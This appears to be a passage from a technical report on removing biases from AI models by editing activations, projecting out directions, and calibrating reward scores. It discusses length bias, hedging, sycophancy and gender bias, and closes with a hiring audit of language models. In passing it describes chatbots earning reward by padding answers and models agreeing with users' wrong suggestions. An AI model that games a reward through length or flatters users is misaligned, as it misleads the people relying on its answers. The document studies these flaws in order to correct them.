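Adversarial training changes a model's weights until the cue is hard to detect. Developers can also find where a finished model encodes the cue and edit its activations each time it runs. They choose the strength of the edit, and an edit that is too strong reverses the encoded cue.

### Finding a direction and removing it

The activations at one stage of a language model form a list h of several thousand numbers. To find the cue, developers run the model on examples with and without it, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction p of length 1. The product p·h, called the component of h along p, measures how strongly a given input activates that direction. Fein and colleagues applied this to reward models, using the edit

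h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where α is the strength. Since p·p = 1, the component that remains is

p·h′ = p·h − α(p·h)(p·p) = (1 − α)(p·h)

An α of 0.5 halves the component, and an α of 1 sets it to zero. Values above 1 reverse its direction, and at 2 the reversed component is as large as the original.

The formula describes the component, but the cue may also reach the output through other directions. Suppose a cue raises a score by 4 points, with +5 coming through p and −1 through everything else. If the remaining steps are linear, the cue's effect after the edit is 5(1 − α) − 1. The effect is zero at α = 0.8 and −1 at α = 1, so setting the component to zero would slightly reverse the dependency.

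Something similar may explain part of Fein and colleagues' results on hedging. They took the direction from pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the edit, five reward models chose a correct answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged. At α = 1, this penalty fell to between 0.5 and 1.8 points in three models. In the other two, it became −1.5 and −3.6 points, a small advantage for hedged answers. The edit therefore came close to removing the bias, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1 per cent. The same method also reduced length bias in reward models.

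### Setting a component to zero or to its average

Zero may be an unusual value for a component. Suppose it averages 6 for A names and 4 for B names, so that the overall average m is 5. Instead of shrinking the whole component, developers can shrink its distance from m:

h′ = h − α(p·h − m)p

| α | Towards zero, A and B | Towards the average, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 and 2 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
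| 1 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| 1.5 | −3 and −2 | 4.5 and 5.5 |
| 2 | −6 and −4 | 4 and 6 |

Both edits remove the difference between the groups at α = 1. But if a later step adds this component to a merit score and compares the total with a threshold, the edit towards zero lowers the average applicant's total by 5 points and turns many acceptances into rejections. The edit towards the average leaves the overall acceptance rate roughly unchanged. For a reward model edited just before a linear final step, the choice between the two edits doesn't affect rankings, because it shifts every answer's score by the same amount.

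Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, ran into this problem when they took a gender direction found in one set of sentences and applied it to a new dataset, in which the small model Qwen-1.8B had to fill in a missing pronoun. Most of the new sentences had a component on the female side of zero, including many for which the model preferred "he". The edit therefore corrected the male-leaning sentences too little, and raising α from 1 to 1.5 did not help.

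They then subtracted the average activation of a sample of the new sentences before applying the edit. With this change, an α of 1.5 brought many more sentences close to neutral, although according to the formula the component was already reversed, at half its original size. An α of 2 produced a mirror image of the original biases. The α that makes the output neutral therefore has to be found by testing the output.

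### What INLP and LEACE guarantee

After an edit removes one direction, a classifier may still detect the cue in others. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the cue from a weighted sum of the activations, then removes the direction that the classifier uses. It repeats this on what is left until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

Fein and colleagues used one round of INLP to check how many directions a cue occupied. They scored how well a classifier could separate the two groups before and after that round (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). For hedging in a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.55, so one direction held nearly all the linear information. For length in a much smaller model, the score fell only to 0.77 from 1.00. Further rounds would presumably lower it more, but each round also deletes whatever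 else the model stores along the removed direction.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the activation and μ is its average over the data. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the group averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Because the formula subtracts only the deviation from μ, it sets the component to its average. For a cue with two values, it removes at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). Among edits of this linear form with the same guarantee, it changes the activations least.

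If every group has the same average activation, no linear predictor can predict the cue with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual one for classifiers. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss within a group is at least as high as the loss on its average output for that group. A linear predictor's average output for a group is its output for the group's average activation. If those average activations are equal, the predictor can therefore do no better than giving everyone the same output. The converse also holds, so if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, every group has the same average activation.

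The representation can still carry information about the cue when both groups have the same average. Suppose that after the edit some component is 1 for nine in ten A names, −9 for the tenth, and 0 for every B name. Both groups average zero, so a fully trained logistic regression learns nothing from this component. But an A name ranks above a B name nine times out of ten, and a cutoff at 0.5 sorts 95 per cent of names correctly if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about rankings, that equal means need not make every linear score uninformative.

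Making the group averages equal can leave nonlinear information about the groups completely intact. If the component is +3 for half the A names, −3 for the other half and 0 for B names, both groups average 0, but the component's absolute value still separates every A name from every B name. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they could make the same distinction.

Making group averages equal can even create a reversal if the groups differ in merit. Suppose a model stores merit in one number and the name in another, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The two groups are the same size, and average merit is 7 for A applicants and 5 for B applicants. LEACE sets the name to 0.5 for everyone, lowers stored merit by 1 for A applicants, and raises it by 1 for B applicants. Both groups now average 6, but an A applicant and a B applicant who each had a merit of 7 now have 6 and 8. A model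 that used only merit would therefore acquire a two-point penalty for A names. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this global protection from protection that holds among people with the same task label. In this example, developers could also take the direction from counterfactual pairs, which differ in name but not in merit, and remove only the name.

### Recovering the cue after an edit

The best-known evidence of incomplete removal comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. An early correction removed the component along the direction from "she" to "he" from words such as "nurse" that have no gender by definition. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before this correction and used an algorithm to sort all 1,000 into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the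 original leanings for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent in the uncorrected embedding. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words correctly identified the original leanings of 88.9 per cent of 4,000 others, down from 98.3 per cent before the correction.

The words kept their old neighbours after the correction. "Nurse", for example, was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The clustering algorithm separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so its result shows that some of the remaining gender information was linear. The correction had removed one direction, but the two sets of words still had different averages along others.

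Adversarial training may remove more of this structure. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, repeated the clustering test on an embedding trained only on the text of Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. Accuracy was 99.4 per cent before debiasing, 88.9 per cent after projection and 66 per cent after adversarial training; 50 per cent would mean no separation. The embedding contained only 1,312 words, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at a realistic scale.

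Whether a correction appears to work can depend on the test. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, compared three corrections for gender bias in BERT-large, an older language model. One of them, a projection, lowered a bias score based on word probabilities but raised another based on distances between embeddings, while a correction that retrained the model did the opposite. Using a probe, they found that the embeddings kept significant gender information, and none of the corrections alone consistently made later classifiers fairer.

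Training a model to stop using a cue in its predictions can make the cue easier to find in its internal representation. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes because the second sentence repeats a string of words from the first. To discourage this, the researchers used bias-model ensembles and *debiased focal loss*, which weights each example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability that a small bias model gives to the correct label. A higher γ therefore shifts the main model's training further away from examples that the bias model predicts well.

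They then trained a linear probe on each model's representation to detect the repeated words. They calculated a *compression* score rather than relying on accuracy alone. This score measures how much the representation shortens a message listing the probe's labels, and a higher score means the cue is easier to extract. The table gives their results on MultiNLI for the four corrections that used a very small BERT as the bias model. The last column covers only test examples where the words repeat but the correct answer is no.

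| Training | Compression | Accuracy on misleading examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Ensemble, bias model trained first | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Ensemble, both trained together | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Focal loss, bias model trained first | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, both trained together | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The cue was easiest to extract from the models that improved most on the misleading examples. Within one method, raising γ from 1 to 4 also made the cue easier to extract. Improved accuracy correlated positively with extractability in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, though each correlation is based on only six to eight models. But on another dataset, SNLI, two methods improved accuracy on misleading examples while making the cue slightly harder to extract.

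One possible explanation is that a model has to detect the repeated words before it can discount them. In that case, a stronger encoding would be part of the correction, and a probe would be a poor test of whether the correction worked. Accuracy on misleading examples is also an incomplete test, because a model that had fully reversed the dependency would get the best score, as on VQA-CP.

### Losing useful information

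The opposite risk is that an edit removes information the model needs. To test this, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would prefer high confidence on questions where it can identify the correct answer, and low confidence where it cannot. The table shows the correlation between the preferred confidence level and the model's correctness after they removed the directions for the three levels at different strengths.

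| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

For Skywork-Qwen-8B, an α of 1 more than doubled the correlation, which suggests that the edit removed a general preference for confident wording and left the useful signal. In the two Llama-based models, which were already better calibrated, an α of 1 removed much of the useful signal, and 0.5 worked better.

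At α = 1.5 the correlation was close to zero in every model, so the preferred confidence was no longer strongly related to correctness. Under the formula, the components had reversed at half their original strength, but reversed calibration would have made the correlations clearly negative. A reversed preference is still possible, but this measure can't detect it, because a reward model that almost always preferred "low" would also have a correlation near zero.

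Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests, was harder to remove without side effects. On BIG-bench questions that Skywork-Qwen-8B could otherwise answer, the edit cut its agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But the edit also cut useful agreement, where the user was right and the model would have been wrong, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. On mathematics questions, the edit raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent and cut its useful agreement from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent. The direction separated agreement from disagreement, and linear classifiers could barely tell useful agreement from harmful agreement in most of the models.

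Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found the direction in chatbots by taking the model's average activations when it gave in to a misleading cue, such as a user saying that the answer is C, and subtracting its average activations when it resisted. They then subtracted a fixed multiple of this direction from every input's activations, regardless of the size of the input's own component along it.

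Across five model families, the edit corrected 7.4 to 20.1 per cent of the errors caused by the cues. An edit of the same strength in a random direction corrected less than 5 per cent. The edit also made the models get wrong 2.3 to 9.6 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly despite the cue. On Llama-3.1-8B, these figures were 7.4 per cent corrected and 3.6 per cent lost, so the edit would raise accuracy overall only if the cue misled the model on more than about a third of the questions it could otherwise answer. When the prompt contained no misleading cue, the edited models correctly answered 94 to 98 per cent of the questions they had previously got right, compared with 99 per cent for a random direction.

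A cue's own direction also worked better than directions taken from other cues. In a separate test on Llama at a higher strength, it corrected 29.2 per cent of the cue's errors, compared with an average of 21.9 per cent for the others.

Cyberey and colleagues came much closer to complete removal on the dataset they had used to find their gender direction. They asked eight models which gender a sentence indicated and measured the gap between the probabilities of female and male answers. They squared the gaps before averaging so that opposite biases could not cancel. At α = 1, the typical gap fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.50 to 0.07 in Ministral-8B. In the other six models, the remaining gap was between 0.12 and 0.37.

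These figures also suggest that the edit did some harm. The researchers had replaced explicitly gendered words in only half the dataset, so many of the remaining sentences presumably stated a gender, and naming it was the right answer. A gap near zero means that the model could no longer do so. Cyberey and colleagues did not test the models' general abilities after the edit.

### Edits to image generators

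Image generators allow a similar edit. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the difference between its noise predictions with and without the user's prompt. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) added a second prompt describing the overrepresented group. After a short warm-up, they subtracted that prompt's guidance at each step, which pushed the image away from the group. For nurses, the second prompt contained words such as "woman", "long hair" and "makeup".

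They generated 200 images of each occupation with the edit and 200 without it, using the generator SDXL, and two people labelled every image.

| Prompt and targeted group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, female | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Firefighter, white | 88.5% | 11.3% |
| CEO, elderly | 55.8% | 0.5% |

The nurses went from 99.5 per cent female to 87 per cent male. Kupssinskü and colleagues count this as a gain in fairness because their measure, like stereotype scores, depends only on the distance from an even split, and 13 per cent female is closer to half than 99.5. For CEOs, the share of young people rose from 1.3 to 87.5 per cent, and the researchers acknowledge that the edit produced a different bias of about the same size. The age figures are rough because the two labellers agreed on only half of the original CEO images.

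The overshoot is unsurprising because the edit pushes every image away from the same group. If nearly all the images start out female, a push strong enough to change a typical image will change most of them. An even split would need a carefully chosen strength, or an edit applied to only some of the images.

The edit also changed attributes it did not target. The share of elderly nurses rose from 2 to 33.5 per cent, and the share of white CEOs fell from 94 to 52.8 per cent. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that the model's internal representation mixes gender, age and ethnicity, so that changing one changes the others.

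## Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers

A reward model can depend on the length of an answer, much as a screening model can depend on a name. Developers have tried many of the same corrections, such as changing the training data, subtracting an estimate of length's effect, and editing the activations.

### Where the preference comes from

When developers train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, they usually assume that the choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

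P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

If people choose the longer answer more than half the time, a reward model can predict their choices better by scoring longer answers higher. The skew is modest. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that a rule favouring the longer answer reproduces 57.1 per cent of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. If the reward model's only input were which answer was longer, a 57 per cent rate would lead it to score that answer ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28 points, higher.

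A bonus that small can still change a chatbot's behaviour a lot, because the chatbot can earn it on every prompt by writing more. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the improvement chatbots got from existing reward models (cited in Huang, Qiu and colleagues, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, 2024).

Reward models also seem to exaggerate the skews in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had picked that answer 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4 per cent. On the researchers' counterfactual pairs, the average correlation across the five features between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.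 For length, the reward models preferred the padded version 60.1 per cent of the time.

Some of the preference for long answers is justified. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and that the rise levels off after about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### What happened in models trained on curated data

Developers can curate preference data so that it no longer teaches a model to favour long answers. Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models whose developers had done this, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older DeBERTa-based model whose developers had not.

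The school mathematics problems in their test came from the GSM8K collection. The researchers had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times longer while keeping the answer, raising the average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

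| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

When the two solutions were about equally long, DeBERTa picked the right one no more often than by guessing, so its score of 83.7 per cent on padded solutions came from their length.

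In the four newer models, padding had the opposite effect, lowering a solution's score. Padding the correct solution raised the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a short wrong solution above it from 19 to 44 per cent. All four models still favoured the correct solution more often than not.

Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to the curation. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the newer models also differ from DeBERTa in their underlying language models and the rest of their training. The three Skywork models share a training process but use different language models, and their penalties ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 points. Training on the same data can therefore overcorrect by different amounts in different models.

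The padded solutions also went through a rewrite that the other two did not. If the rewrite introduced mistakes or clutter, part of the drop would reflect lower quality. Padding the wrong solutions as well would have helped check this, because a pure length penalty should lower their scores by a similar amount.

Balancing the data can also make a reward model worse at recognizing when a longer answer is better. Lamparth and colleagues describe two methods tested by Bu and colleagues (2025). One balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. The other trained a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, and used only the quality output. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

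### A reversed effect with a positive correlation

The newer models show the opposite sign on a different measure, the correlation between score and length. On RewardBench 2, the general test of reward models, this correlation was positive for all four, ranging from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.47 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. It was 0.61 for DeBERTa. A developer who looked only at these figures would conclude that the newer models still favoured long answers and needed a stronger correction.

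Both results can be right. The RewardBench 2 correlation pools answers to different prompts, and the longer answers may also be better. The mathematics test compares solutions to the same problem with the same final answer, so it comes much closer to measuring a dependency on length.

The measures also gave conflicting results for a correction. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B's activations, the gap on the mathematics problems shrank from 25.0 to 6.4 points, but the RewardBench 2 correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The correlation also rose slightly in the three Skywork models. Fein and colleagues expected this, since undoing a penalty on long answers raises those answers' scores. The edit would seem to have made the bias worse if judged by the correlation alone.

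### Fine-tuning on padded answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected finished reward models by briefly training them further on counterfactual data. They started with pairs from the original training data in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, for example by padding it. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewritten one. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

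In every new pair about length, the padded answer is labeled worse, so training on these pairs alone could make the reward model prefer shorter answers, as training only on counter-stereotypes can reverse a stereotype. The final preference depends partly on the mix of new and ordinary examples.

The reward models' preference for the altered answer fell for all five features. The average distance between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed. The models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5 per cent of cases, down from 39.4. Most of that improvement came from vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). The improvement for length was only 3.4 points, which could be chance, since people had judged just 100 pairs per feature.

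The training overcorrected for two features, lists and flattery. Before this training, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often than people did. Training against these features raised the models' disagreement with human judgement from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. Comparing the models' preferences with people's beforehand would have shown that neither feature needed a correction in that direction.

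### Subtracting a fixed penalty

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. The simplest adjustment subtracts a fixed amount for each character:

adjusted score = r(y) − α × length

Huang and colleagues followed earlier work and set α to 0.001, so an extra 500 characters lowered an answer's score by half a point. How much that matters depends on the reward model's scale. In Fein and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2, half a point is about a twentieth of preferred answers' average lead over rejected ones in Skywork-Qwen-8B (10.7 points), almost a fifth of the lead in AllenAI-Llama-8B (2.8 points) and a hundred times the lead in DeBERTa (0.005 points).

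The same length penalty undercorrects some reward models and overcorrects others. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, it lowered the average size of the correlation between length and score only from 0.29 to 0.21. Huang and colleagues found that it changed no choices in some models that strongly favoured long answers, and report that it made others prefer shorter answers.

The penalty still helped on average. It raised accuracy on RewardBench, and chatbots trained on the adjusted scores did better than those trained on the original ones. But the right α depends on both the reward model and the range of answer lengths, so it has to be found separately for each model and each set of answers. A penalty can also affect other behaviour. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, one made a chatbot overconfident.

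### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang and colleagues' own method, regression calibration, estimates the length effect from the scores themselves. It takes a large collection of scored answers and predicts the score from the length. For each length, it fits a straight line through the answers closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and reads off the predicted score. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Then it subtracts the prediction from each answer's actual score:

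calibrated score = r(y) − predicted score at that length

The correction is on the reward model's own scale, so there is no α to choose. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers in the collection really are better on average, the curve includes that difference, and the calibration removes it along with the bias.

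Calibration worked much better than a fixed penalty by Huang and colleagues' measures. It reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02. Calibration alone lowered the accuracy of 5 of the 33 models, by about one point at most. Applying a penalty first and then calibrating raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average.

They also told chatbots to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible, and measured how much each chatbot's win rate varied with the instruction. On this measure, where lower is better, eight reward models with a strong length bias scored between 12 and 38 per cent with a fixed penalty and between 9 and 12 per cent with calibration.

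The method also works for other countable features. Calibrating for list formatting raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.86 points on average. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) proposes a different correction for several such features, which it measures by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols for bold text.

### Effects across prompts and within them

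Calibration pools answers to many prompts, but training a chatbot only requires knowing which answer to a given prompt is better. The effect of length can differ between the pooled answers and the answers to a single prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, another has answers of 400 and 500, and, for simplicity, the calibration fits a single straight line.

| Prompt | Length, tokens | Original score | Score after calibration |
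|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| First | 200 | 1.1 | −0.72 |
| Second | 400 | 4.0 | 0.36 |
| Second | 500 | 4.1 | −0.45 |

Before calibration, the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.1 points more than the shorter one, a slope of 0.001 per token. A line through all four points has a steeper slope of 0.0091, because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting 0.0091 per token brings the pooled slope, and therefore the pooled correlation, to exactly zero. But it leaves a slope of 0.001 − 0.0091 = −0.0081 within each prompt, so the shorter answer now scores 0.81 points more. The calibration has turned a slight preference for long answers into a preference for short ones that is about eight times as strong.

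The pooled slope is a weighted average of two others. One is the slope within prompts, 0.001. The other is the slope between the prompts' averages, which is 3 points over 300 tokens, or 0.01. If s is the share of the variation in length that lies between prompts, measured by squared deviations, then

pooled slope = s × between-prompt slope + (1 − s) × within-prompt slope

In the example, s is 0.9. After the subtraction, the slope that remains within prompts is

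s × (within-prompt slope − between-prompt slope)

which is 0.9 × (0.001 − 0.01) = −0.0081. It is zero only if the two slopes are equal or if every prompt has the same average length. The error can also go the other way. If hard mathematics problems lead to longer solutions and lower scores, the between-prompt slope is negative, and the calibration adds a bonus for length within each problem.

Subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the line would avoid this. In the example, the fitted slope would then be 0.001, and removing it would leave no dependence on length. Lamparth and colleagues similarly recommend corrections that stay the same when the scores of all answers to a prompt shift by the same amount.

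### Testing the calibration within prompts

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues reported testing regression calibration on the five reward models from the mathematics experiment. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and to each GSM8K problem. They fitted the calibration on some prompts and tested it on others by having each reward model pick its highest-scoring answer out of the 64. They also tested Fein and colleagues' method, which uses a probe to remove the length direction.

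The calibration succeeded when judged by pooled answers, as the average size of the correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the correlations within prompts.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, calibrated | AlpacaEval, probe | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, calibrated | GSM8K, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
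| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 |
| Average size | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |

On AlpacaEval, four of the five models had a negative correlation between length and reward after calibration. Three of them had started with a positive correlation, so calibration reversed their preference. The fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, had started negative and became more so. On GSM8K, all five models ended with a positive correlation, including two that had started slightly negative. The formula for the remaining slope allows both outcomes, and the GSM8K result would make sense if harder problems led to longer solutions with lower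 scores.

Calibration mostly had little effect on the quality of the chosen answers. On GSM8K, it lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent and changed the other four models' accuracy by 0.6 points or less. On AlpacaEval, a language model compared the answers chosen with and without calibration, and the researchers adjusted the results for length. The calibrated choices won between 48.2 and 51.2 per cent of the time, significantly less than half for two models and significantly more than half for two others.

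These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found clear benefits from training chatbots on calibrated scores. They also compared answers to the same prompt, training the chatbot to prefer the highest-scoring of five answers to the lowest-scoring for each of about 60,000 prompts. Compared with training on the original scores, calibration raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and about 7 for a Gemma model.

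The choice of reward models may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues tested two models that strongly favoured long answers. In the later test, calibration also worked well on DeBERTa, which had the strongest preference for length, and brought that preference close to zero on GSM8K. Calibration did harm mainly in newer models, which already had little preference for length within prompts. Huang and colleagues had shown that calibration barely changes a weakly biased model, but they measured bias by the pooled correlation, which can be high even when a model has almost no preference within prompts.

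The lead developers of the competing probe method were on the team that ran the later test. The team used a single untuned setting for the calibration, as Huang and colleagues had, so a tuned calibration might do better.

Zero correlation between reward and length within prompts is also an imperfect target. Among 64 attempts at a mathematics problem, the longest may often be confused, in which case an accurate reward model's scores would correlate negatively with length.

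### Removing the length direction

The probe method identifies a direction in the reward model's activations that represents length, then sets the component along that direction to zero. Fein and colleagues found the direction by comparing padded and concise correct solutions to the same problems. The table shows how much padding changed accuracy on the mathematics test, in percentage points, before and after the edit.

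| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |

The same edit reduced a preference for long answers in DeBERTa and a preference for short ones in the other four models, without reversing either. A fixed length penalty always pushes towards shorter answers, so it would have made the newer models worse. The improvement in Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point in the newer models.

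The edit removed nearly all of DeBERTa's length bias but did not enable it to recognise correct solutions, which it had never learned to do. Afterwards, it picked the correct solution about 46 per cent of the time, whether or not that solution was padded.

The edit also worked when reward models chose among 64 answers. On GSM8K, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Most of that fall came from DeBERTa, but the average for the other four models also fell, from 0.020 to 0.007. Average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, almost entirely because DeBERTa's rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. The other four changed by 0.2 points or less, as one would expect, since they had little length preference before the edit.

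On AlpacaEval, the researchers computed a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to the benchmark's prompts. After the edit, the correlation moved closer to zero in all five models. In four of them, the newly chosen answers beat the original choices 51.5 to 54.4 per cent of the time. In the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation went from −0.061 to −0.011, but the new choices won only 46.2 per cent of the time. That model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell, from 79.8 to 77.9 per cent, after an edit based on the mathematics problems. Its length direction may also carry information about quality.

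## Language models that screen job applicants

Researchers can correct a reward model themselves and measure its scores before and after. With most commercial language models, they see only the finished product and have to infer from its decisions what the developers' corrections did, which hiring audits show is difficult.

### The fourteen-model audit

Gao and colleagues made four pairs of applicant profiles that differed in race for each of about 6,000 job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Crossing race with gender gave another 48,048 pairs, each of a man and a woman of the same race. Each prompt contained one profile and the posting's firm, job title, location and date. The models ran at temperature zero and answered with one word, yes or no.

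The table lists the models from oldest to newest. Gaps are in percentage points. Positive gaps favour White or male names, negative gaps favour Black or female names, and "n.s." marks gaps that chance could explain. The change rates are calculated from the researchers' counts of pairs in which only one of the two names got a yes.

| Model | Race gap | Race change rate | Gender gap | Gender change rate |
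|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (n.s.) | 9.5% | −5.80 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (n.s.) | 3.7% | −0.53 | 4.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 (n.s.) | 7.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (n.s.) | 11.7% | −0.68 | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 | 10.4% |
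| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | 6.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (n.s.) | 7.4% | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 | 5.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that significantly favoured White or male applicants. Its racial gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that the economists Kline, Rose and Walters measured among human recruiters at 108 large American firms. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women.

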